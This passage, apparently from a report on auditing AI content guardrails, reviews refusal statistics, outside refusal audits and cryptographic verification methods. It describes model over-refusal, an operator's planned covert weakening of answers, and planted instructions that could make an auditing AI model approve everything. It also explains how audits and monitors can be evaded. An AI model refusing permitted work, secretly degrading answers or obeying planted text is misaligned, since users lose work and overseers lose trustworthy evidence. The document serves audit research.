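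| Under 5%, for Fable 5's safeguards at launch | Sessions | Early data | Requests per session, rates by subject, and the share that was harmless |
| About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fallbacks under the launch version | Company tests | The starting rate, the test questions, and the change in misses |
| About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions | Interventions per Claude Code session under the earlier safeguards | Expected average | The starting rate, and how much of the drop came from a rule change |

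The 0.03% in the passage that thezvi reproduced was a forecast of how often the safeguard would act, equivalent to 300 requests in a million. It includes both correct and wrongful interventions, so anywhere from none to all of those 300 requests could have been harmless.

The launch figure counts sessions, not requests. If a session contains 20 requests and each has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a safeguard, about 4.9% of sessions will include at least one intervention. "Under 5% of sessions" could therefore describe a guardrail that acts on one request in 400, or on a much larger share of requests if sessions are shorter. The figure also covers only the classifiers that Fable 5 launched with, which Anthropic has since changed.

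Outside testers found much higher rates in some subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collected their results for the launch version. Fable 5 triggered its fallback on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index and refused about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain more science than ordinary use does, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's average.

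Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with the fallback model's answers and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the guardrail must have stopped at least 37% of them. A user who saw only the overall scores would have concluded that the safeguards hardly mattered.

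The 85% figure comes from the August update to the biology classifier. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, which allow more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. Anthropic first said that, in its own tests, the update cut biology fallbacks across its products by 85%. In September, it described the result as 85% fewer interventions on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, which Axios shortened to 85% fewer for "medical or biology questions".

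Those descriptions can differ greatly. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks, 6,000 on elementary questions and 4,000 on professional research. If only the elementary ones fell by 85%, 4,900 fallbacks would remain, a drop of 51%. A virologist who read the shortest version might expect fewer fallbacks in her research, although the update was never meant to reduce those.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no catch rate. Part of the drop could therefore have come from a higher threshold that misses more attacks. Anthropic says the classifier became more discerning. To check this, an auditor would run the same harmless and harmful test sets through both versions and compare their rates of false alarms and misses.

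The 60% figure partly reflects a change in what Anthropic allows. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5's classifiers blocked some of that work on purpose. Allowing it would have reduced interventions even if the classifier had become no more accurate. The announcement also describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which would be a different measurement from a drop in interventions.

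Anthropic also charges for some refusals in the categories where it measures its lowest false-positive rates. A customer charged for a refusal needs to know what share of refusals in that category are wrong, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure. Anthropic could estimate that share from a few hundred labelled cases.

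## Catching an operator that behaves differently when audited

An auditor can trust a measured error rate only if the guardrail treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. An operator that recognises those requests can raise the blocking threshold for them when the audit counts wrongful blocks, or lower it when the audit counts missed attacks. The results can also mislead without anyone intending it. For example, if staff exempt the auditor's account from the usual restrictions so that the tests don't get it closed, the auditor is no longer testing the guardrail that customers use.

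*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from advertising. Meta runs a public library of the ads on its platforms, which regulators can search. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in the paper, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. This cost less than checking every advertiser. An operator could likewise find an auditor's questions in its logs and make sure the guardrail allows them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a similar risk, in which a company that secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises could spot specially built test queries and send only those to the advertised model.

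### Testing without the operator's help

Researchers can avoid this by testing as ordinary customers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks AI models every two weeks to repeat back the same Wikipedia pages and records which ones they refuse. It uses 3,121 pages on 421 social issues. Encyclopedia pages contain little that a guardrail should block. In the summer of 2025, the system tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in English and Chinese. It also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier for developers.

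GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and the moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%. The rates varied widely by subject. On topics heavily censored in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages, while GPT-5 refused only 0.4%.

Repeating the test revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of pages on abortion rose from none to 20%, though that was only two pages. Texas was passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but Dai and colleagues could only speculate about a connection.

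Outsiders can also learn something from the form of a refusal. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, studied 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, most of them released in 2024. They asked each model to describe 2,371 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported. Refusals made up 3.3% of the 156,486 responses, and the researchers sorted them into three kinds:

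| Refusal | How the researchers recognised it | Which models gave it | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | The service returned a moderation error and no answer | Gemini and DeepSeek | Guardrail |
| Canned refusal | The same text came back for many different people | GigaChat, YandexGPT and, rarely, Wenxiaoyan | Guardrail |
| Generated refusal | A second AI model judged that the response declined to answer | All 14, most often YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral | The model's own training |

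Google's Gemini returned far more errors with its default safety filters than with most of them switched off, which supports the link between errors and guardrails. But the researchers list different versions of Gemini for the two runs, so the filters may not explain the whole difference. Sorting responses by their wording can also go wrong, because a model can learn a stock phrase in training and a guardrail can use a language model to vary its wording.

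An auditor who only counts refusals can miss a change in what causes them. In one test in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the guardrail's blocks rose to 98 while the model's own refusals fell to about one, so the total hardly moved. The count can also be far off if software identifies refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) re-examined 28,000 stored answers from models that handle images as well as text. A keyword search had flagged 7,532 of them as refusals, but the corrected estimate was about 138. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by reading the first round of responses themselves to build their list of phrases. When GPT-5 came out, they had to write an almost entirely new list.

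### What outside tests miss

An operator that weakens answers without refusing can look permissive if auditors only count refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes models that never refused but whose answers reached the top of its scale for slant. Similarly, when Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it produced a different one that called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. The researchers could see the substitution because they had asked for an exact copy. A coding request has many acceptable answers, so the hidden weakening that Anthropic planned for Fable 5 would have looked like ordinary poor work.

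Noels and colleagues looked for hidden omissions by comparing models with each other. If at least 80% of the models mentioned that a politician had committed a certain kind of crime, for example, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. By this measure, GPT-4o left out a crime for 9% of 310 politicians from one group of developed countries. Several of the models with the most omissions also wrote the shortest answers, so brevity may explain part of the result. An auditor could compare coding answers in the same way, but would struggle to tell a deliberately weakened model from one that is worse at the task.

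A hidden switch to another model is easier to detect than a weakened answer. *KBF* (2026) uses harmless factual questions to find the limits of a model's knowledge, then compares this fingerprint with a reference model's. Anthropic keeps a conversation on the fallback model after a switch, so an auditor could trigger the guardrail and then ask these questions in the same conversation. A mismatch would show that the service differs from the reference, but not why.

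Test accounts also lack the history of real ones, so their results may not hold for a virologist whose work has triggered dozens of flags. Results from an API can differ from those in the app too. Dai and colleagues had no direct API access to ChatGPT, so they estimated what its users would see by combining the GPT models' refusals with the moderation endpoint's flags.

Outsiders also can't rely on the reason a model gives for refusing. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. It gave that reason for not repeating the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times. An auditor needs the operator's record of the decision to find the real cause.

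### Hiding the audit in a longer list

Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol in which the operator cooperates without finding out which questions the audit uses. It assumes an auditor with the power to impose the procedure, such as a regulator, and an operator that will falsify answers if this helps it pass. The protocol uses private information retrieval, a way of fetching a record from a database without the database's owner learning which record.

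Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a biology guardrail blocks harmless questions more often in Portuguese than in English. The audit would take four steps:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a list of 2,000 harmless questions, half in each language.
2. The operator runs its guardrail on all of them and stores the results in a table. It also sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table, so that it can't change the results later without the auditor noticing.
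3. The auditor picks 400 questions at random and fetches their results. For each one, it sends an encrypted list of numbers with a one at the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The operator multiplies its whole table by this list without decrypting it and returns a result that only the auditor can read.
4. The auditor calculates the difference between the two block rates and compares it with a tolerance set in advance.

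The operator does the same calculation on the whole table every time, so it can't tell a request for question 7 from a request for question 1,900. According to Godinot and colleagues, the auditor in turn learns only the 400 results. (Basic private information retrieval protects only the person asking, so an operator should check that its version also hides the rest of the table. Even the full table would reveal at most 2,000 bits about the guardrail.)

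Hiding which questions are selected matters because very few false answers can change the outcome. Suppose the guardrail blocks Portuguese questions 6 percentage points more often than English ones, and the tolerance is 5 points. If the operator knew which 400 questions were selected, 200 in each language, it could pass by falsifying two answers, since 1% of 200 is 2.

If it knows only the list of 2,000, it has to falsify 10 answers to bring the difference across the whole list down to 5 points. It would still fail about half the time, because the difference among 400 randomly chosen questions can easily be larger than in the full list. To pass reliably, the operator needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues prove that this margin is enough:

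margin = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of audited questions in the smaller group and δ is the chance of failing that the operator accepts. With n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 21 percentage points. This exceeds the whole tolerance, so the operator can at most remove the difference entirely, which takes 60 false answers instead of two. The paper describes its formula as a lower bound on the operator's effort, but the proof shows only that this much falsification is sufficient, so an operator might often pass with less.

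The auditor also needs a way to recognise a false answer. Godinot and colleagues use canaries, questions whose real results the auditor already knows, perhaps because it sent them earlier from an ordinary account. If the operator falsifies a share f of the answers and each canary has a probability q of going unrecognised, then k canaries expose the operator with probability:

1 − (1 − q × f)ᵏ

With 50 canaries and the paper's value of q = 0.8, the chance of detection is 18% if two of 400 answers are false, and about 70% if 60 of 2,000 are false.

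The researchers calculated the effect for models trained on credit, criminal-justice and hate-speech data, assuming the operator wanted to hide half of the difference between two groups. In the case with the largest difference, the protocol with 50 canaries raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. For language groups in the hate-speech data, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the difference was below one percentage point and the smallest group made up 8% of the texts. The share of false answers doubled in all seven cases because of the set-up. The safety margin was always larger than the tolerance, so an operator facing a hidden selection had to hide the whole difference instead of half.

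Fetching the results takes little time or bandwidth. With a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no results, one fetch took about a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of traffic. With a table of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds. These times don't include the preparation, and the operator also has to run its guardrail on every question in the list.

A larger weakness of the protocol is that the operator still sees the full list. It could run a more lenient classifier on all 2,000 questions, and the auditor could detect this only through the canaries, unless the operator also had to prove which program produced the results (see the next section). The operator could also fix its real guardrail for only those questions, so the list has to represent ordinary use. Godinot and colleagues considered letting the auditor send encrypted questions straight to the model, which would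 remove the need for a shared list, but current methods are too slow and often require changes to the model.

They presented the protocol for yes-or-no classifiers and one fairness measure, the difference between two groups' rates of positive results. They expect it to work for other measures, including false-positive rates. A guardrail fits the protocol less neatly because it may delay a request, switch models or react to something said ten messages earlier. The table also contains questions without accounts, so the auditor and operator would have to agree on what kind of account to assume.

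### Sending the same request twice

A simpler test is to send each request twice, once from the declared audit account and once from an ordinary account that the operator doesn't know about. If the operator treats audit requests differently 2% of the time, the chance that 150 such pairs show at least one difference is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

With 50 pairs, the auditor has a 64% chance of catching the operator. If the operator cheats only 1% of the time, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) uses a similar design to catch companies that inflate the amount of text they bill for. It sends two versions of each of 20 questions, and adding questions mainly helped to catch companies that cheated only some of the time.

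But guardrails and models also give different results for the same request when the operator is honest. When Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times. At that rate, two identical requests would get different results 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). The model always refused the page on the history of abortion and never refused the page on skilled workers. Variation seems to be greatest for requests near the boundary between allowed and refused, where an operator would also find it easiest to cheat unnoticed.

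Over several rounds of testing, 5.6% of the pages got both answers and refusals from GPT-4.1, compared with 2.0% from GPT-5 and 0.2% or less from DeepSeek. These figures reflect changes in the models as well as chance, so an auditor can't use them directly as a baseline and instead needs control pairs, in which both requests come from ordinary accounts.

If 2% of the control pairs differ, an auditor who tests 150 pairs would see at least one difference about 95% of the time, even if the operator is honest. If special treatment raised the rate among audit pairs to 4%, the auditor would need about 1,100 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 95% confidence level. Dai and colleagues estimated that a year of weekly tests would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees, and that repeating the queries to measure variation could multiply that cost by a hundred.

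Auditors can use fewer pairs if they also record which account each difference favours. Ordinary variation should favour each account equally often, so 1,000 pairs with 2% ordinary variation would produce about 10 differences each way. If the operator also let through 20 audit requests that it would normally block, the split would be about 30 to 10. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

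The auditor should use several ordinary accounts of different ages, because a new account may get stricter treatment for reasons unrelated to the audit. Both requests in a pair should go out within minutes of each other. If the operator retrains its classifier between them, the difference in results could look like cheating. The ordinary account should send its request first. Otherwise the operator could copy the question from the audit account and adjust its guardrail before the ordinary account sends it, much as Meta reportedly did with the regulators' searches.

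### Test accounts and the rules against them

Undeclared testing can break an operator's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argued that terms written to deter malicious users also forbid some safety research, and that companies enforce them by suspending accounts. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

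A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. HackerOne (2026), which helps companies find security flaws through outside researchers, published a standard version for AI in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some restrictive terms, and to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests Claude through Google Cloud might need it from both Anthropic and Google. Adoption is voluntary. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the safe harbour.

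The large AI companies have kept tighter control of outside testing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selects testers through an application process and commissions their work. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing for the sole purpose of finding a reportable vulnerability. Someone who counts how often a guardrail blocks harmless virology questions isn't looking for a vulnerability, so the policy may not protect them. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

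Asking the operator for permission can also spoil the test, because an operator that knows which accounts are used for testing can treat them differently. A safe harbour could instead let researchers add the accounts to their sealed list of test requests. A third party would open the list when the test ended or the operator restricted one of the accounts.

Even with a legal promise, the guardrail can flag harmful-looking prompts, and those flags can affect later tests on the same account. The auditor should therefore keep such prompts off the accounts it uses for matched pairs. Small numbers of harmless questions, like those in *KBF*, carry less risk. Volunteers whose accounts have years of ordinary use could send some of these questions to test whether account history changes the result.

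For harmful-looking prompts, the auditor needs separate accounts and should record when the operator first restricts each one. If the operator restricts an account after 40 of 300 prompts, the auditor shouldn't count the other 260 as attacks the guardrail caught, because the operator may have blocked them based on the sender rather than the text.

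## Proving claims about a guardrail nobody outside may see

Test accounts can reveal that an operator treats two customers differently, but not which rules it applied. An auditor with privileged access can read the rules, but must still trust that the operator handed over the right file. Three tools can replace part of that trust. A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes a file's content without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the program that ran inside it.

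| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The complete rule file and a random number | A short fingerprint, published before any dispute | That the operator really runs this file, until an auditor reruns some decisions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The hidden classifier, its fingerprint and a set of requests | A proof of one exact claim about the results | The mathematics, the choice of requests, and that customers get the same classifier |
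| Trusted execution environment | A public program and any hidden files it uses | A signed statement that identifies the program, the input and the output | The maker of the hardware, and every part of the service outside the sealed area |

### Fixing the rule before the dispute

To make a fingerprint, the operator runs a file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same string. An operator can therefore publish a classifier's fingerprint the day the classifier goes into service and show the file to an auditor a year later, who can check that the fingerprint matches.

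*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes using commitments for automated decisions such as loan approvals, tax audits and visas. Courts that authorise surveillance have a similar problem, because the target mustn't find out but the public wants to know that nobody is misusing the power. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to their secret surveillance actions and later prove that they acted consistently.

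Suppose a guardrail stops a virologist's question about a measles vaccine, and she suspects that the operator made up the reason afterwards. A commitment would let an auditor check this in four steps:

1. On May 1 the operator puts the classifier's weights, the threshold of 0.62, the written rules and the code that prepares the text into one file, version 14. It adds a long random number and publishes the fingerprint in a dated public log.
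2. On May 10 the guardrail stops the question. The operator stores everything the classifier read, the score of 0.66 and the action. The notice gives the virologist the version number and a fingerprint of this record.
3. In June she appeals. The auditor opens the version 14 file and the record on the operator's premises and calculates both fingerprints again. If they match the published ones, nobody has changed either file since May.
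4. The auditor runs the classifier on the stored text. A score of about 0.66 confirms that version 14 required the block.

If the rerun gives 0.58, version 14 would have let the question through. Perhaps the operator ran another file, adjusted the score because of her account's history, or left something out of the record. The auditor can't tell which from the score, but the operator now has to explain a specific discrepancy. (Scores can also vary slightly between machines, so both sides should agree on a tolerance beforehand.)

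The random number prevents guessing. If the committed file contained only a threshold with two decimal places, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all 101 possible values and find the one that matched. The records need random numbers too, because some requests are short enough to guess.

Commitments also help when the operator can't keep the text and the virologist has to send it again for her appeal. If the operator has kept a fingerprint of the request, the auditor can check that she hasn't removed anything. This works only for material she has, so it wouldn't cover search results that the classifier read but she never saw.

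An operator could still cheat by committing to both a strict file and a lenient one, then opening whichever suits the dispute. The log has to record which version applied to which customers and when, and outsiders should keep copies so the operator can't show different logs to different people. The auditor also needs to rerun decisions nobody has disputed. As with the paired requests in the previous section, a random sample of 150 would probably catch an operator that used a different file for 2% of decisions.

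### Proving a result without showing the classifier

If a company publishes only a commitment, somebody has to open the committed file to check it. According to *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs lets the public check a log of automated decisions, including whether every decision followed the same policy.

To make such a proof, the operator first rewrites the classifier as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. It then proves that it knows hidden values w for which:

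C(x, w) = y

Here C is the circuit, x is the public input, w contains the secret weights and y is the public result. For a guardrail, x could be the request and the fingerprint of version 14, and y could be "blocked". The auditor can check the proof without learning w, and the operator can't produce a valid proof of a false result.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses these proofs to detect when a company feigns uncertainty. Many systems make no decision when their confidence is low, which can prevent harmful mistakes. A dishonest lender could abuse this by labeling unwanted customers' applications "uncertain" and sending them to a review so burdensome that many applicants give up, while regulators see few outright rejections. An AI operator with a wide safety margin has a similar excuse, since it openly blocks requests it isn't sure about.

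The researchers built the attack first and called it Mirage. They retrained a model so that, for a chosen group, its confidence in the correct answer moved towards:

ε + (1 − ε) / C

In this formula, C is the number of possible answers and ε is a small number that keeps the correct answer slightly ahead. With two answers, "will repay" and "won't repay", and ε = 0.2, the confidence is 60%. A lender that declines to decide below 80% would turn away the whole group. In the credit test, the group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan. The altered model still made correct predictions for 94% of them, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found nothing.

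The attack leaves a gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. To check for the gap, the lender commits to its model and the auditor supplies reference cases with known answers. The lender proves what confidence the committed model gave each case, keeping the values hidden, and sorts the cases into bands by confidence. For every band it then proves that this gap is below a published tolerance:

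gap = |share of correct answers − average confidence|

If the model averages 60% confidence on 200 cases and gets 188 of them right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.34. The auditor learns only whether every band passed.

| Data | Targeted group | Share of the data | Gap in the targeted band | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | One rectangular area | 5% | 0.37 | 0.03 seconds |
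| Credit | Young, low-score applicants for home-improvement loans | 2% | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 8% | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds |
| Photographs of objects | Willow trees | 1% | 0.58 | Under 333 seconds (estimate) |
| Faces | White men | 23% | 0.33 | 333 seconds (estimate) |

At these speeds, proving 1,000 credit cases would take seven minutes on the researchers' laptop. Proving 1,000 face cases would take nearly four days and require about 1.3 terabytes of communication.

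A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. The test can also miss an attack, and detection became much harder when the researchers removed members of the targeted group from the reference data.

Rabanser and colleagues also proved that the owner of a neural network can always add parts that recognise a chosen kind of input and change the model's confidence only on those inputs. A proof that the committed model ran correctly therefore can't rule out special treatment, which may be built into the weights. Proving that the owner trained the model honestly would help, but current methods can do this only for simple models.

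A guardrail needs a more sensitive test than a loan model. In the first section's example, the operator blocks any request whose estimated chance of being harmful is above 0.001. To block a rival's harmless questions, the operator could raise their estimates from 0.0001 to 0.002. A test with a tolerance of 0.05 would not detect this. To be 95% confident that the estimates were too high, the auditor would have to check about 1,500 requests from real traffic with estimates near 0.002 and find that none was harmful. Many guardrails also produce scores that aren't meant as probabilities, so there may be no calibration to test.

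The operator could instead prove a simpler claim, for example that version 14 blocks at most 20 of the auditor's 1,000 harmless questions. This would also strengthen the previous section's hidden-selection audit, because the operator could no longer run the questions through a more lenient classifier than the one it had committed to.

### When a proof is worth its cost

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that runs zero-knowledge proofs as a routine part of maintaining an AI system. In its example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. The bank commits to a list of approved inputs and to a bundle containing the circuit, the weights and the tables needed for the calculation. Each proof refers to both commitments, so the bank can't quietly substitute a different model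 or easier inputs. The bank has to make new proofs whenever it updates the bundle.

The proof covers a rounded version of the model, because circuits work with whole numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error at up to 0.1%. At a threshold of 0.62, that is an error of about 0.0006, so a request that scores 0.6203 and is blocked by the real guardrail might pass in the rounded version. The auditor and the operator would have to agree in advance on how to treat such cases.

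A larger gap is that the bank can produce valid proofs about the approved model while giving customers a different one, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. The researchers call this the deployment integrity gap, and their framework doesn't close it. They suggest adding sealed hardware that reports which model is running, or a signed log that links every answer to the committed bundle. For a guardrail, the fingerprint in each notice could be part of that log.

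Generating proofs is slow even for tiny models. A model with 110 parameters ran in 4.7 microseconds, but proving that run took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Checking the proof took about 0.14 seconds. Proofs for five image models with up to 3.5 million parameters each took just under eight seconds, although the largest model needed 30 times as much calculation as the smallest. The researchers explain that the software padded all five circuits to the same size. They also ran each model only once, so these times are a poor guide to how long proofs for larger models would take.

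Scaramuzza and colleagues consider this cost justified for audits on demand, where someone wants evidence about a single decision that anyone can check months later without trusting a hardware maker. A scientist's appeal against a closed account would fit that description. (Evidence that has to last for decades needs a different kind of proof, with larger files and slower checking, because a powerful quantum computer could break the mathematics behind the most compact ones.)

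For continuous traffic, they recommend methods that need less computation. Even with the 110-parameter model, proving a decision takes 0.6 seconds, so a service with 100 million exchanges a day would keep nearly 700 computers busy around the clock. If it proved only one decision in 1,000 and recorded fingerprints of the rest for spot checks, the average would fall to about 1.5 milliseconds per decision. Sealed hardware is faster still, at roughly one to two times the normal running time in the studies they cite, but a flaw in the hardware can expose the secrets and make the evidence worthless.

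The first stage of Anthropic's guardrail, as Cunningham and colleagues described it, seems to need little computation to prove, because it is a weighted sum like the one the 110-parameter model calculates. But the numbers it adds up come from inside Claude, so an auditor given a proof of only the sum would have to trust that those numbers were genuine. Proving where they came from would mean proving a run of the whole language model.

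### Sealing the program that runs

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used sealed hardware to stop developers from advertising a guardrail and then leaving it out. The system has five steps:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper, a public program that handles every message to and from the agent.
2. The sealed area loads the wrapper and calculates its fingerprint. The developer then adds the agent, which stays private.
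3. A user sends a request, and the agent answers under the guardrail's control.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the wrapper's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the request and the answer.
5. The user calculates the fingerprint of the published wrapper, compares it with the one in the statement, and checks the signature with the cloud company's public key.

The researchers tested this on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They simulated three kinds of cheating by changing the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. The guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer than without the sealed area, and each signature added a tenth of a second. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, mainly because everything in the sealed area has to fit in memory. An operator that already rents large machines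 would probably see a smaller increase.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating the statement as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A malicious developer can also practise with an agent against an open-source guardrail until the agent gets past it. If the wrapper has a flaw, a private agent that can run commands might bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest restricting the agent to text instructions.

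In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers. The signed statement therefore covered the wrapper's call to Llama Guard, but users had to trust the company to run the right classifier.

Their system keeps the agent private and makes the guardrail public. An operator with secret detection rules would need to change it so that the public wrapper loads the weights and thresholds from a hidden file. The wrapper would calculate that file's fingerprint and include it in the signed statement, alongside the wrapper's own. A user could then check that version 14 from the public log had processed her request, without seeing what that version contains. An auditor who had opened the same file could tell her whether its contents matched the operator's claims.

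The hidden file should contain only numbers, because hidden code could change what the wrapper does. Even then, by the result from Rabanser and colleagues, the numbers could encode special treatment for some customers. The published code could rule out other kinds of cheating. If it sends a notice whenever the score passes the threshold, the operator can't hide an intervention by this guardrail. The code also can't use a gentler threshold for an auditor if it never receives the account's name.

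The main model would also have to run inside the sealed area. Otherwise, a sealed classifier's records could correctly show that it let a request through while the model outside gave a deliberately worse answer. Two of the three methods Anthropic planned to use to covertly weaken Fable 5's answers changed the model's internal calculations or added extra weights. Sealing a large model takes specialised chips, and it would slow down the generation of every answer as well as the guardrail's checks.

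### Asking questions about private files

A signature can show that version 14 ran, but an outsider may want to know something less exact, such as whether staff ever wrote a rule aimed at one company. Nobody can reduce that question to arithmetic. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) puts an AI model inside the sealed area to read the private files and answer questions about them.

The owner first calculates a fingerprint of every file, which prevents changes during the audit. The outsider then asks a question, and the model lists, searches and reads files until it can output "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other output. The outsider gets a signed certificate for each answer but no explanation. The model's reasoning goes into an encrypted report that only the owner can open, for instance in court. Every file the model reads also enters a running fingerprint that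 both sides sign.

A reply chosen from four options reveals at most two bits, so a 40-question limit caps the leak at 80 bits per session. That is too little to copy a classifier's weights, but one well-chosen question could reveal whether a guardrail looks for a particular phrase. An operator would need to review the questions beforehand and limit the number of sessions.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code behind 21 computer-science papers, treating the code as private. A second AI model broke five broad questions into smaller ones. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. The system returned "yes" for 18 papers, "partial" for two and "no" for one when asked whether the code implemented its paper. When Rowstron paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system returned "no" every time.

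The system was less consistent on three questions that required judgement: whether the code seemed complete, how good it was and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers shouldn't have depended on which paper the system had read, yet 18 of 63 changed between the two runs. An operator could therefore use such a system for factual questions, such as whether the threshold changed in June, but a person would need to answer questions of judgement, such as whether a rule treats virologists reasonably.

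The experiment simulated the sealed hardware because the computer's processor lacked it. The auditing model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers, so a guardrail operator using the same setup would send parts of its detection rules to another AI company. Rowstron expects sealed versions of such models to become available. A smaller model could run entirely inside the sealed area, but with weaker results.

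The owner could also hide text in the files that instructs the auditing model to approve everything. Rowstron's system doesn't prevent this, but it leaves signed evidence of which files the model read. That evidence would be harder to use against a guardrail operator, whose training and test sets are full of text that people wrote to manipulate AI models. An investigator might struggle to tell a planted instruction from an ordinary example.

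### Checking a secret list of banned images

In 2021 Apple proposed a filter that the public couldn't inspect. It would have checked iCloud photos against a list of fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Such systems use private hash matching, which compares a user's content with the list without showing the user the list or showing the company any content that doesn't match. Critics feared that someone could add lawful images, such as political ones, to the list.

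In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) present protocols that give the public three guarantees: outside groups have approved the hash list, particular lawful content isn't on it, and users eventually learn of false matches. They add that technology alone can't fully resolve whether people should trust the list or the software.

Outside approval gives weaker assurance for guardrails than for lists of banned images. A child-protection group can examine the images behind a list one by one, but a learned classifier has no list of banned requests to examine. Outsiders could read the classifier's written rules, test it and sign the fingerprint of the version they tested. By signing, they would vouch for the rules and the test results, but not for how the classifier treats requests they never tried.

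The guarantee about lawful content carries over, but only for individual requests. A public-health agency could publish 500 ordinary questions about vaccines, and the operator could prove that version 14 of the guardrail allows each one. Evaders would learn nothing they couldn't find out by sending the questions themselves. But the proof wouldn't cover a question with one word changed, or the same question after ten earlier messages. The operator could also train the next version to allow those 500 questions and little else.

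Telling users about false matches carries over best to guardrails, and an operator can usually do it immediately. If the operator has kept an investigation secret, guaranteeing delayed notice would help, because a public program could release the notice after, say, 90 days. Deciding which users are owed a correction is harder for a guardrail than for image matching. A reviewer can see that a holiday photo isn't the banned image it matched, but experts can disagree about whether a question on growing a virus was harmless.

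### What outsiders still have to judge

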